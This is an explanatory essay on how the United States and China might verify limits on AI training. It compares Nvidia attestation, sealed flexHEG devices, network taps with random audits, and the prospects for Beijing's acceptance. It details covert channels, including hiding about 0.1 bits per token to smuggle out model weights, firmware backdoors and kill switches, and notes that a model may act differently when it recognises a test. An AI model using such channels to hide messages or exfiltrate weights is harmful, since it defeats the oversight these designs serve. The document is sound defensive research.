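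A tool built for use against a rival can still help verify agreements with that rival. The United States and the Soviet Union built reconnaissance satellites to spy on each other, then agreed in 1972 to use them to verify limits on missiles and not to interfere with each other's. But each country had its own satellites, and neither had to install the other's equipment in its missile bases. China would be relying on firmware signed by an American company and would have nothing equivalent of its own inside American chips.

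The changes to the bill since 2025 have had a mixed effect on this problem. The sponsors dropped the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which was the provision Beijing had most reason to fear. But they also dropped workload verification, and an AI agreement that limited what companies could train would need that more than it would need location checks.

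## How proposals for verifying AI agreements deal with an untrusted chipmaker

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of large AI models, the cheapest way to check each other's data centres would be to use features that the manufacturer had built into the chips, since GPUs can already sign statements about themselves. Both states would have to trust those features. The inspected state would need to believe that they send out nothing beyond the agreed report and that nobody can use them to disable the chips. The verifying state would need to believe that nobody can forge the reports.

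Because Nvidia is an American company, China would worry about leaks and kill switches if American inspectors were checking Nvidia GPUs in Shenzhen. If Chinese inspectors were checking Nvidia GPUs in Texas, China would worry that the company might help the US government forge the reports. The United States would have the same two worries about Huawei's processors.

### One attestation report, from chip to verifier

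In a post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer studying the company's Hopper GPUs described the steps of remote attestation, almost all of which rely on Nvidia.

1. The verifier sends the server a new random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one. This step doesn't rely on Nvidia.
2. The driver passes the request to a small processor inside the GPU, which returns a signed list of measurements. These are hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the firmware. The driver can't change a signed list unnoticed. But Nvidia designed the processor that takes the measurements, and a chip built to misreport would put a valid signature on a false list.
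3. The verifier checks the signature against the GPU's certificate, and the certificate against Nvidia's own key. It has to trust that Nvidia kept no copy of the chip's secret key and never certified a fake chip.
4. The verifier asks whether the certificate is still valid. Nvidia runs the server that answers, which NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes as a real-time service, so the company could declare a sound chip invalid.
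5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for approved firmware. Nvidia signs and hosts these values too. If it had approved a version containing a backdoor, a chip running that version would pass.

Nvidia can also withdraw its approval of a driver or firmware version. Its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a withdrawn version is "no longer usable" and that users must switch to another. A GPU running the withdrawn version would still calculate but would fail attestation, as it would with a revoked certificate.

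The inspected state also reveals some information. NVIDIA states in its privacy notice that its attestation service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity.

Even an honest attestation report covers little of what an AI agreement would need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists attestation on AI chips as needing more research before governments could rely on it, because Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support jobs that run on several GPUs at once, such as training a leading model.

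### Sealing the chip inside an open design

One way to handle an untrusted GPU is to enclose it with a processor that everyone can examine. Three linked reports for ARIA, a British government research agency, call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could then certify, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing exactly how much computing it used. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to ruin the AI chip.

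The GPU itself could remain closed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest placing the guarantee processor on the GPU's data path, perhaps by modifying its network card, so that the evidence doesn't come from the GPU. The states would then have to trust the guarantee processor's maker instead of Nvidia. The main safeguard they propose is publishing the processor's whole design, so that both states' engineers can search it for hidden functions and ask for a justification of every choice.

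A published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes stationing representatives of each bloc in the factories and testing about one finished device in a thousand, with detailed scans of some of them. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. If the saboteur had altered only ten, it would be about 1 per cent. This is a serious gap because, as the paper accepts, a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. The paper also proposes distributing devices to customers at random, which would make it harder to get an altered one to a chosen target.

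States that couldn't agree on one design might each supply a guarantee processor. Every output would have to pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. This protects well against forgery, since a false report would need a matching flaw in both processors, but less well against sabotage, since either state could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

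Petrie and colleagues also describe an optional rule under which the guarantee processor would block the AI chip unless its owner installed an update about every three months. A group of states could control the updates. This would be an openly declared kill switch, and an inspected state would have to trust the group never to withhold an update.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would tolerate a 1 to 2 per cent increase in costs in normal conditions, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with high-level political support. They estimate that flexHEG chips with the processor built in would displace ordinary chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding the processor to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years to develop a version that checks location, and about another year to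 produce and install it.

Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which no longer looks achievable. A hardware lab at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, planned to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later. The enclosure may be the hardest part, since engineers have better methods for checking a processor's logic than for showing that an enclosure will resist attack by a determined state.

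### Trusting every supplier, or sending inspectors

In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation in California, Scher and Thiergart discuss a shared data centre where a verifier could re-run part of the work that the inspected state had declared. Neither state could rely on the centre's computers without confidence in every firm along the supply chain. They write that it is unclear how to get that confidence, and they call the shared infrastructure "a tall order".

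The proposals rely on physical access where the technology isn't trustworthy. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure none left. This could start immediately if governments agreed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, likewise gives firmware-based tracking only a supporting role, because current AI chips would probably not withstand attacks by a state.

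Inspectors could also limit what the chips do by restricting their cables. GPUs that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers need very little. A group of 128 GPUs could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside, enough to send out text but not to join a large training run. The inspected state would not have to show anyone its code, and no hidden function in Nvidia's firmware could make the slow cable faster. But the method will weaken as researchers find ways to train models with less communication between sites.

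For governments, the loss of secrecy is a bigger drawback of these measures than the expense. Foreign inspectors would enter some of a country's most sensitive buildings, and cameras would remain there after the inspectors left.

### Several layers, and devices with a single job

Most verification proposals from 2025 are designed to avoid depending on any one manufacturer. Baker and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, a violation would escape all three one time in eight.

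A backdoor in Nvidia's firmware would directly compromise only the first of the six layers. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, though their value depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal those people are.

The Oxford group's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) favours separate devices over new features in AI chips, because finished chips are so hard to inspect. Each device would do one simple job, such as recording network traffic. Older factories could make the devices, with both states taking part in production, and a focused effort might have them ready in several months.

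The devices would hash the inspected state's data. The state would later encrypt the data and send it to a neutral data centre that the parties had built and secured together. Computers there would check that the data matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

Existing GPUs could also produce the hashes using their confidential-computing features, but that would require trusting Nvidia again. Harack and colleagues suggest running both systems in parallel so that each checks the other. They think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. It is still unknown what this would cost at scale, or how to design a neutral data centre secure enough for state secrets. The neutral site would also need a manufacturer to supply its own processors.

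### A design that trusts neither side's processors

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, goes furthest in removing the need to trust the manufacturer. It assumes that the two states are adversaries with the world's best hackers. It treats every processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it made it domestically. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can hide a function in a chip by changing the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The change adds no circuits and doesn't alter the layout, so a scan is very unlikely to reveal it.

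Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of checking how a chip was made and finds that none gives enough protection by itself.

In Cankaya's design, the only parts both states trust are those without a processor, mainly optical splitters. A simple splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. Each state brings its own processors, and the other state uses splitters to copy whatever those processors send out.

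In a simple example of the procedure, a customer sends one question to a chatbot in a Chinese data centre, and the United States is the verifier.

1. The question and the answer travel along a fibre between the GPUs and the outside world. An American-made network tap reads all the traffic on that fibre, computes hashes of it and sends only the hashes to the American side.
2. A splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
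3. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in some property of the light. Chinese equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and back and sends it out on a new schedule. Another splitter lets the Americans confirm that the hashes have not changed.
4. The operator keeps the full traffic. Later the Americans choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the data behind them. If it has altered the data, the hashes won't match.
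5. The data goes into an isolated audit room inside the Chinese data centre. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the hashes, re-runs the computation and tests whether it complied with the agreement.
6. If the clusters agree, a minimal result goes to both governments. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

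The inspected state can see everything that leaves the American tap, and the verifying state relies on a tap it made itself, so neither needs Nvidia to confirm that a report is genuine.

Re-running a large model takes powerful processors, and the clusters that do it could use Nvidia GPUs even if the state relying on the check does not trust them. A small processor made by that state would give the GPU the inputs but withhold the answer the operator had recorded. A GPU with a backdoor meant to hide cheating would not have the recorded answer to copy, so it could match that answer only by doing the calculation.

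Ordinary network traffic also contains numbers that computers pick at random, and a cheat could replace them with a secret message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes overwriting these numbers with ones that neither state controls. Each state commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the system then combines the two. As long as one state chose its number at random, the other can't predict or steer the result.

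### How random checks catch a cheat

The audit room would need enormous computing power to re-run everything, so it re-runs only a random sample. Suppose the operator has secretly altered 1 per cent of its records. Each check then has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an honest record. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one altered record is

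1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

Cankaya's figures show that the odds of catching a cheat depend on the share of records altered and hardly at all on the total number of records. In one example, a group of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. Three hundred checks would cover only one request in 57 million, but the odds would be practically the same for a much smaller data centre with the same share of altered records.

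| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are altered | Chance of detection if 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

An operator that altered only one record in a thousand would probably escape detection in a day of 300 checks. If it continued for ten days, it would face 3,000 checks and have a 5 per cent chance of escaping. Sampling works better here than for finding altered chips, because training a large model in secret takes a vast number of calculations, while a spy may need only one altered device. But the operator must not be able to predict the sample, and the Americans must already hold the hashes when they choose it.

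The calculation also assumes that a failed check means cheating, when the cause might be a software bug. If one in 10,000 honest records failed, an audit of 300 checks would have about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.9999^300). Daily audits would then produce about 11 false alarms a year between two governments that already suspect each other.

Readers who commented on Cankaya's draft thought the problem would be worse. AI programs would do part of the screening by judging whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and such programs make mistakes. A cheat could go unnoticed among the false alarms, which the verifier might get used to dismissing. Cankaya recognises that the two states would need an agreed way to tell faults from cheating, but the draft doesn't provide one.

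### Costs, prototypes and remaining leaks

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He also wants it to use parts already on sale and take only weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of their network device runs at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link in a data centre. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at full speed, though it was not designed for two states that distrust each other. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying network taps and has begun experiments on proving that a computer's memory is empty.

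The largest leak they have identified is in the AI model's own answers. A re-run may differ slightly from the original because of the order in which a GPU rounds its numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. A cheat could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, or fragment of a word. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden channel would carry

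200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

That would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-runs would close the channel. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly in software, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published code that makes a leading model give identical results every time. One reader accepted that exact re-runs were practical for a finished model but expected them to be much harder for training. Cankaya proposed starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards.

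Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the audit room. They let an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, so no American processor would have to handle Chinese secrets. One existing system takes 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so three GPUs could complete 300 checks in a day. Larger models would take longer, and reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside such a proof remains an open problem.

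Until then, the design depends heavily on guards and walls. A hidden radio, or a signal along a power cable, could carry results past the tap. Cankaya thinks it realistic to limit such channels to less than a few kilobits per second. The audit room would need far stricter protection because American equipment inside it would handle Chinese models and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The American cluster could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer and blocking a result, so the two states would have to agree on how many faults to allow.

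Network taps also reveal nothing about a data centre that the inspected state never declared. One reader objected that the scheme needs a chip-tracking method that both states trust, and Cankaya agreed but left this outside the design. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing chips that draws on chipmakers' records. This would still involve Nvidia, but other governments could check its sales figures against factory output and customs data, which is much easier than searching its firmware for a backdoor.

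States that trusted none of this would have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they could let each other see everything their AI chips run, which would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from the rival state confirm that the chips had no power. The inspectors could do this without trusting Nvidia, but the owners would lose the use of their chips.

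## Whether Beijing could accept American hardware as a verifier

Systems that don't rely on Nvidia are mostly drafts and small prototypes, whereas Nvidia's attestation already works on many of the chips it has sold. An agreement could therefore start years earlier if Beijing accepted reports from American chips. Some analysts expect it to refuse, because an American company's features are subject to American law. Others think it might accept an open design that both countries helped make and both had to use. A third group proposes checs that don't require either country to trust a foreign chip.

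### What Chinese scholars have asked for

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), which Tsinghua University in Beijing posted in August, argues that governments should not wait for trust before they start verifying. Dong Ting, an associate professor there, notes that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to depend on the other's good intentions. Dong writes that AI verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

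Most of the article is about testing models. Dong wants outside parties to run repeatable tests and AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could prove some of this to an outsider without revealing the model or its data. The article does not discuss chips, but a security feature in the GPU is one obvious source of such records. If Nvidia designed that feature alone, it would not be a joint project, and it would hardly be independent if Nvidia also signed the firmware. Dong makes a similar complaint about safety evaluations built on American companies' closed models, which Beijing cannot separate from those companies' interests.

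*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how to turn broad safety goals into checkable claims. Its twelve authors, who include Chinese and Western scholars, describe checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They write that finding acceptable arrangements will require talks with public authorities, so the paper is not a proposal from either government.

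Dong's article quotes Xi Jinping on keeping AI "under human control". Dong's centre is at Tsinghua, a state university, and its founding director was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. All this suggests that Chinese scholars may safely argue for verification in public, but it doesn't show that any official has adopted the idea.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, is closer to the people who write the rules. Its head, Brian Tse, said in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the organisation sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies. It could bring a proposal to officials but could not commit them to it. Tse also discusses cooperation that includes shared red lines and emergency planning, which two governments could start without special hardware.

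Chinese laboratories have shown some interest in the risks. According to a second commentary from Dong's centre, CISS, agreement on the importance of AI safety is emerging in China too. The commentary mentions Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek. A laboratory could share that concern and still refuse to let an American company's firmware report on its work.

### Why Beijing might refuse

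Nvidia has to obey American law wherever its chips are. In 2018 the Commerce Department stopped American companies from supplying ZTE, and it could use an export rule to make Nvidia stop serving a Chinese data centre. If attestation relied on Nvidia's servers, the data centre might then fail a treaty check even though it had kept to the agreement and its chips had no backdoor.

Chinese commentators already connect American controls with tampering. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the US export rule of January 2026, which sent H200s through the United States for testing, had heightened Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) warned that hackers might exploit the location checks in the Chip Security Act. The concern is technically reasonable, and Nvidia had made much the same argument against kill switches.

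Some American analysts also expect resistance. Andrew Lohn of CSET told a congressional commission in April 2026 that the Communist Party may fear relying on foreign technology "that could be cut off in a crisis or conflict". In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) adds that the Party is acutely aware that developers could build hidden triggers into AI models. He still supports location checks on exported chips because he thinks their value in stopping smuggling justifies some drawbacks.

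These objections are mostly to one-sided American controls, so they are weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a treaty that also opened American data centres to inspection. Bloomberg reported that Beijing was willing to let commercial companies buy H200s. Much of the most advanced AI work takes place in commercial data centres, and a government that tolerates the chips there might also tolerate an openly declared report from those chips.

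But accepting the reports would be a bigger step than buying the chips. A company that comes to distrust its GPUs can disconnect them. Under a treaty, disconnecting a GPU might count as a violation, and the judgment of whether China had complied would depend partly on an American company's signature.

### An open design that both countries made

Some researchers think the solution is to prevent any one country from controlling the feature. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* for flexHEG, the sealed device with an openly designed guarantee processor. The processor would apply the agreed rules inside the data centre without sending details of the work to a foreign regulator. A quorum of authorised parties, perhaps delegates to an international agency, would have to approve every update. A commenter on the article asked, "If you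 were Xi, would you accept this solution?"

Aarne and Petrie, who helped develop the idea, doubt that an existing commercial security feature would be good enough. Chip companies rush to release products and usually design against criminals, who are less capable than hostile states. Their security features are also closely tied to the rest of their chips, so other manufacturers could not easily copy them. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting from open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, and Caliptra, which checks a processor's firmware when it starts.

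An open design would not answer every Chinese objection. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, so a Chinese engineer could read the design but would know that American companies had made the original choices. Dual_EC_DRBG was also a published standard, and it was still suspected of containing a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie accept that a sufficiently suspicious state might insist on a new design that both sides developed together from the start.

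They also consider having each bloc build equipment for the other's chips. This could work for the tamper-proof enclosure, because American makers would have every reason to stop Chinese operators from opening it, and vice versa. They reject the exchange for the guarantee processor, which decides whether the chip may run, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing function could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. On this reasoning, Beijing could accept an American enclosure but not an American guarantee processor inside it.

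Washington might be less willing than Beijing to accept a reciprocal arrangement. American companies would have to put a partly Chinese device beside their most valuable chips, while the FCC refuses to authorise many products that contain even one Huawei processing component. Members of Congress who want location checks on chips abroad have not offered to accept Chinese-designed checks on chips in the United States.

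### Checks that need no foreign chip

The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose would let both governments avoid relying on foreign processors. But Beijing would have to accept American equipment in its data centres, as well as physical monitoring to make sure that no cable bypassed the tap.

The preferred position for the tap would also make Beijing uncomfortable. Customer traffic usually arrives encrypted, and the data centre decrypts it at the entrance. The tap would sit just inside, where it could read customers' questions and the model's answers. Chinese technicians could check what the tap sent out, but Beijing's security officials would still have to approve an American device that reads such data inside the country.

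*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do. It doesn't cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Even a method that doesn't require trusting the chip would still require access to the building where the chip is kept.

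### Whether Washington would trust Huawei's chips

An agreement would also have to cover Chinese processors, which reports from American chips would miss. These made up about two-fifths of the AI cards shipped in China in 2025, or 1.65 million cards. If five of them did the work of one top Nvidia GPU, together they would equal 330,000 such GPUs, more than the 200,000 in the large data centre that Cankaya used as an example.

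Huawei could give its Ascend processors an attestation system like Nvidia's, but Washington would have good reasons to doubt the results. Chinese law would let the state order Huawei to certify false reports and keep the order secret. If American inspectors had as much trouble as the British did matching Huawei's source code to its machine code, a valid report would show only that an Ascend chip was running software Huawei had approved.

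In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them. The warning did not concern backdoors or attestation, but an American inspector who ran tests on Ascend chips might need an exemption from the rules.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China succeeds, it will have less to fear from an American kill switch, but Washington will find Chinese data centres harder to verify. Nvidia would have no obvious reason to help a Chinese customer deceive American inspectors, whereas Huawei might have to.

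Beijing would have the same doubts about Nvidia's reports from American data centres, so neither country can reasonably rely solely on attestations from the other's own hardware. If Beijing accepted Nvidia's reports while Washington rejected Huawei's, the deal would also be hard to present in China as one between equals.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The only round of official US–Chinese AI talks under President Biden took place in Geneva in 2024. It made no meaningful progress, and diplomats rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. The two governments agreed to try again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that disputes over access and verification could disrupt the new talks.

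During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, links the incident channel to a near miss that CNN had reported that month. An AI tool had led American military analysts to think that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran, and troops were preparing to board it when a senior analyst rejected the report. Neither government has confirmed the link.

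The same commentary says that the US trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda, and that the two sides had not agreed on who would decide what counted as a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that details of who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert were still not public in mid-November.

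Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for more "communication and coordination" on AI's security risks. The Xinhua article does not mention verification.

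Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. He did not say how this would be checked, and no chip feature could check it. A GPU can sign a statement about the software it ran but can't show whether an officer considered the output before ordering an attack.

On the public record, the governments were discussing warnings and testing methods but had not begun to negotiate checks on each other's data centres. Some experts thought this was about right for now. At a Brookings Institution event in October, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that he preferred to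 start with standards and guidelines. Bessent expected the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### American X-rays outside a Soviet missile plant

States have sometimes narrowed an agreement to avoid intrusive checks. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article about limits on advanced AI, points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the ones that required such checks.

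The Soviet Union later accepted much more. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, it agreed to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked very similar. The Americans therefore needed to know what was leaving the missile plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The treaty let up to 30 American inspectors live there and monitor the gates around the clock for as long as 13 years. They installed an American X-ray system called CargoScan, which let them see inside closed missile containers.

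Several conditions made this acceptable. Soviet inspectors had the same right to monitor a former missile plant at Magna, in Utah. The host country could examine the inspectors' equipment when it arrived and refuse anything that could do more than the inspection required. CargoScan also stood outside the production line, so it could not damage a missile or keep one from working.

Even so, Soviet officials worried that the X-rays would reveal more about the SS-25 than the treaty required. In March 1990 they sent missiles out of the plant unscanned while the two sides argued about how the machine would operate. The governments settled the procedures soon afterwards, and monitoring continued until 2001. The dispute shows that a state can object to a piece of foreign equipment without leaving the agreement, provided somebody has the authority to renegotiate its use.

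The comparison with a GPU fails partly because the X-ray machine was separate from the missile, so the Soviet Union could have unplugged it without losing any weapons. A chip with built-in attestation is both the verifier and the hardware being verified. Engineers could also examine an X-ray machine far more thoroughly than a processor with 80 billion transistors, and the X-ray machine's makers could not change how it worked overnight with a signed update.

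The INF Treaty also banned a whole class of large missiles, which had to leave the factory through a gate. AI chips are small and legal, and the same chip can be used to answer medical questions or to train a prohibited model. Cankaya's network tap resembles the equipment at Votkinsk more closely than Nvidia's attestation does, because the tap sits at the exit and the host can examine what it sends.

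### What acceptance would depend on

Control of the signing keys matters most, because whoever can approve new firmware can change what the feature does. Suppose five parties hold keys and any three can approve an update. If the United States and two allies held three of the keys, they could change firmware in Chinese data centres over China's objection. Requiring all five to agree would prevent that but could delay urgent repairs. If each party independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a given repair, at least three would approve it 99 per cent of the time, but all five would approve it only 59 per cent of the time.

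Beijing would find a feature that can disable chips much harder to accept than one that only reports. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want chips to block forbidden computations, because a penalty might come too late if the result was a catastrophe. This is a serious argument, but Beijing would have to install the function that the CAC accused Nvidia of hiding. A report-only feature would give less protection, and Beijing would still have to satisfy itself that the feature could do nothing else. The network tap raises a milder version of the problem. Traffic passes through it, so if it failed the data centre would lose its connection, but the GPUs would keep working and technicians could bypass the tap.

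The agreement would also have to keep verification separate from export enforcement, although *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the same checks could serve both. Dong writes that when the language used to describe a real risk is also used to justify excluding a competitor, the two purposes become difficult to distinguish.

Smuggled chips are a practical obstacle to verification. By one estimate, China has about a million Nvidia chips that Washington had restricted. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need a full list of China's chips, but an honest list would give American prosecutors evidence against the suppliers. China would probably leave those chips off unless the agreement kept the list from the Commerce Department or included an amnesty. American politicians who have spent years fighting smuggling would find either concession hard to accept.

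Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, and he wants Washington to use the threat of trade restrictions to obtain a mutual deal. If he is right, even a perfectly neutral verification chip would not persuade China to accept a permanent American lead.

How much Beijing would lose by refusing American hardware depends on the alternatives. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blogger who writes as David (in Somerville) notes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. Beijing would therefore lose little by refusing Nvidia's attestations while nobody is negotiating a limit, but much more if both governments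 became frightened enough to want one within months. The flexHEG and network-tap designs could reduce that loss, but only if engineers finish and test them before the governments need them.
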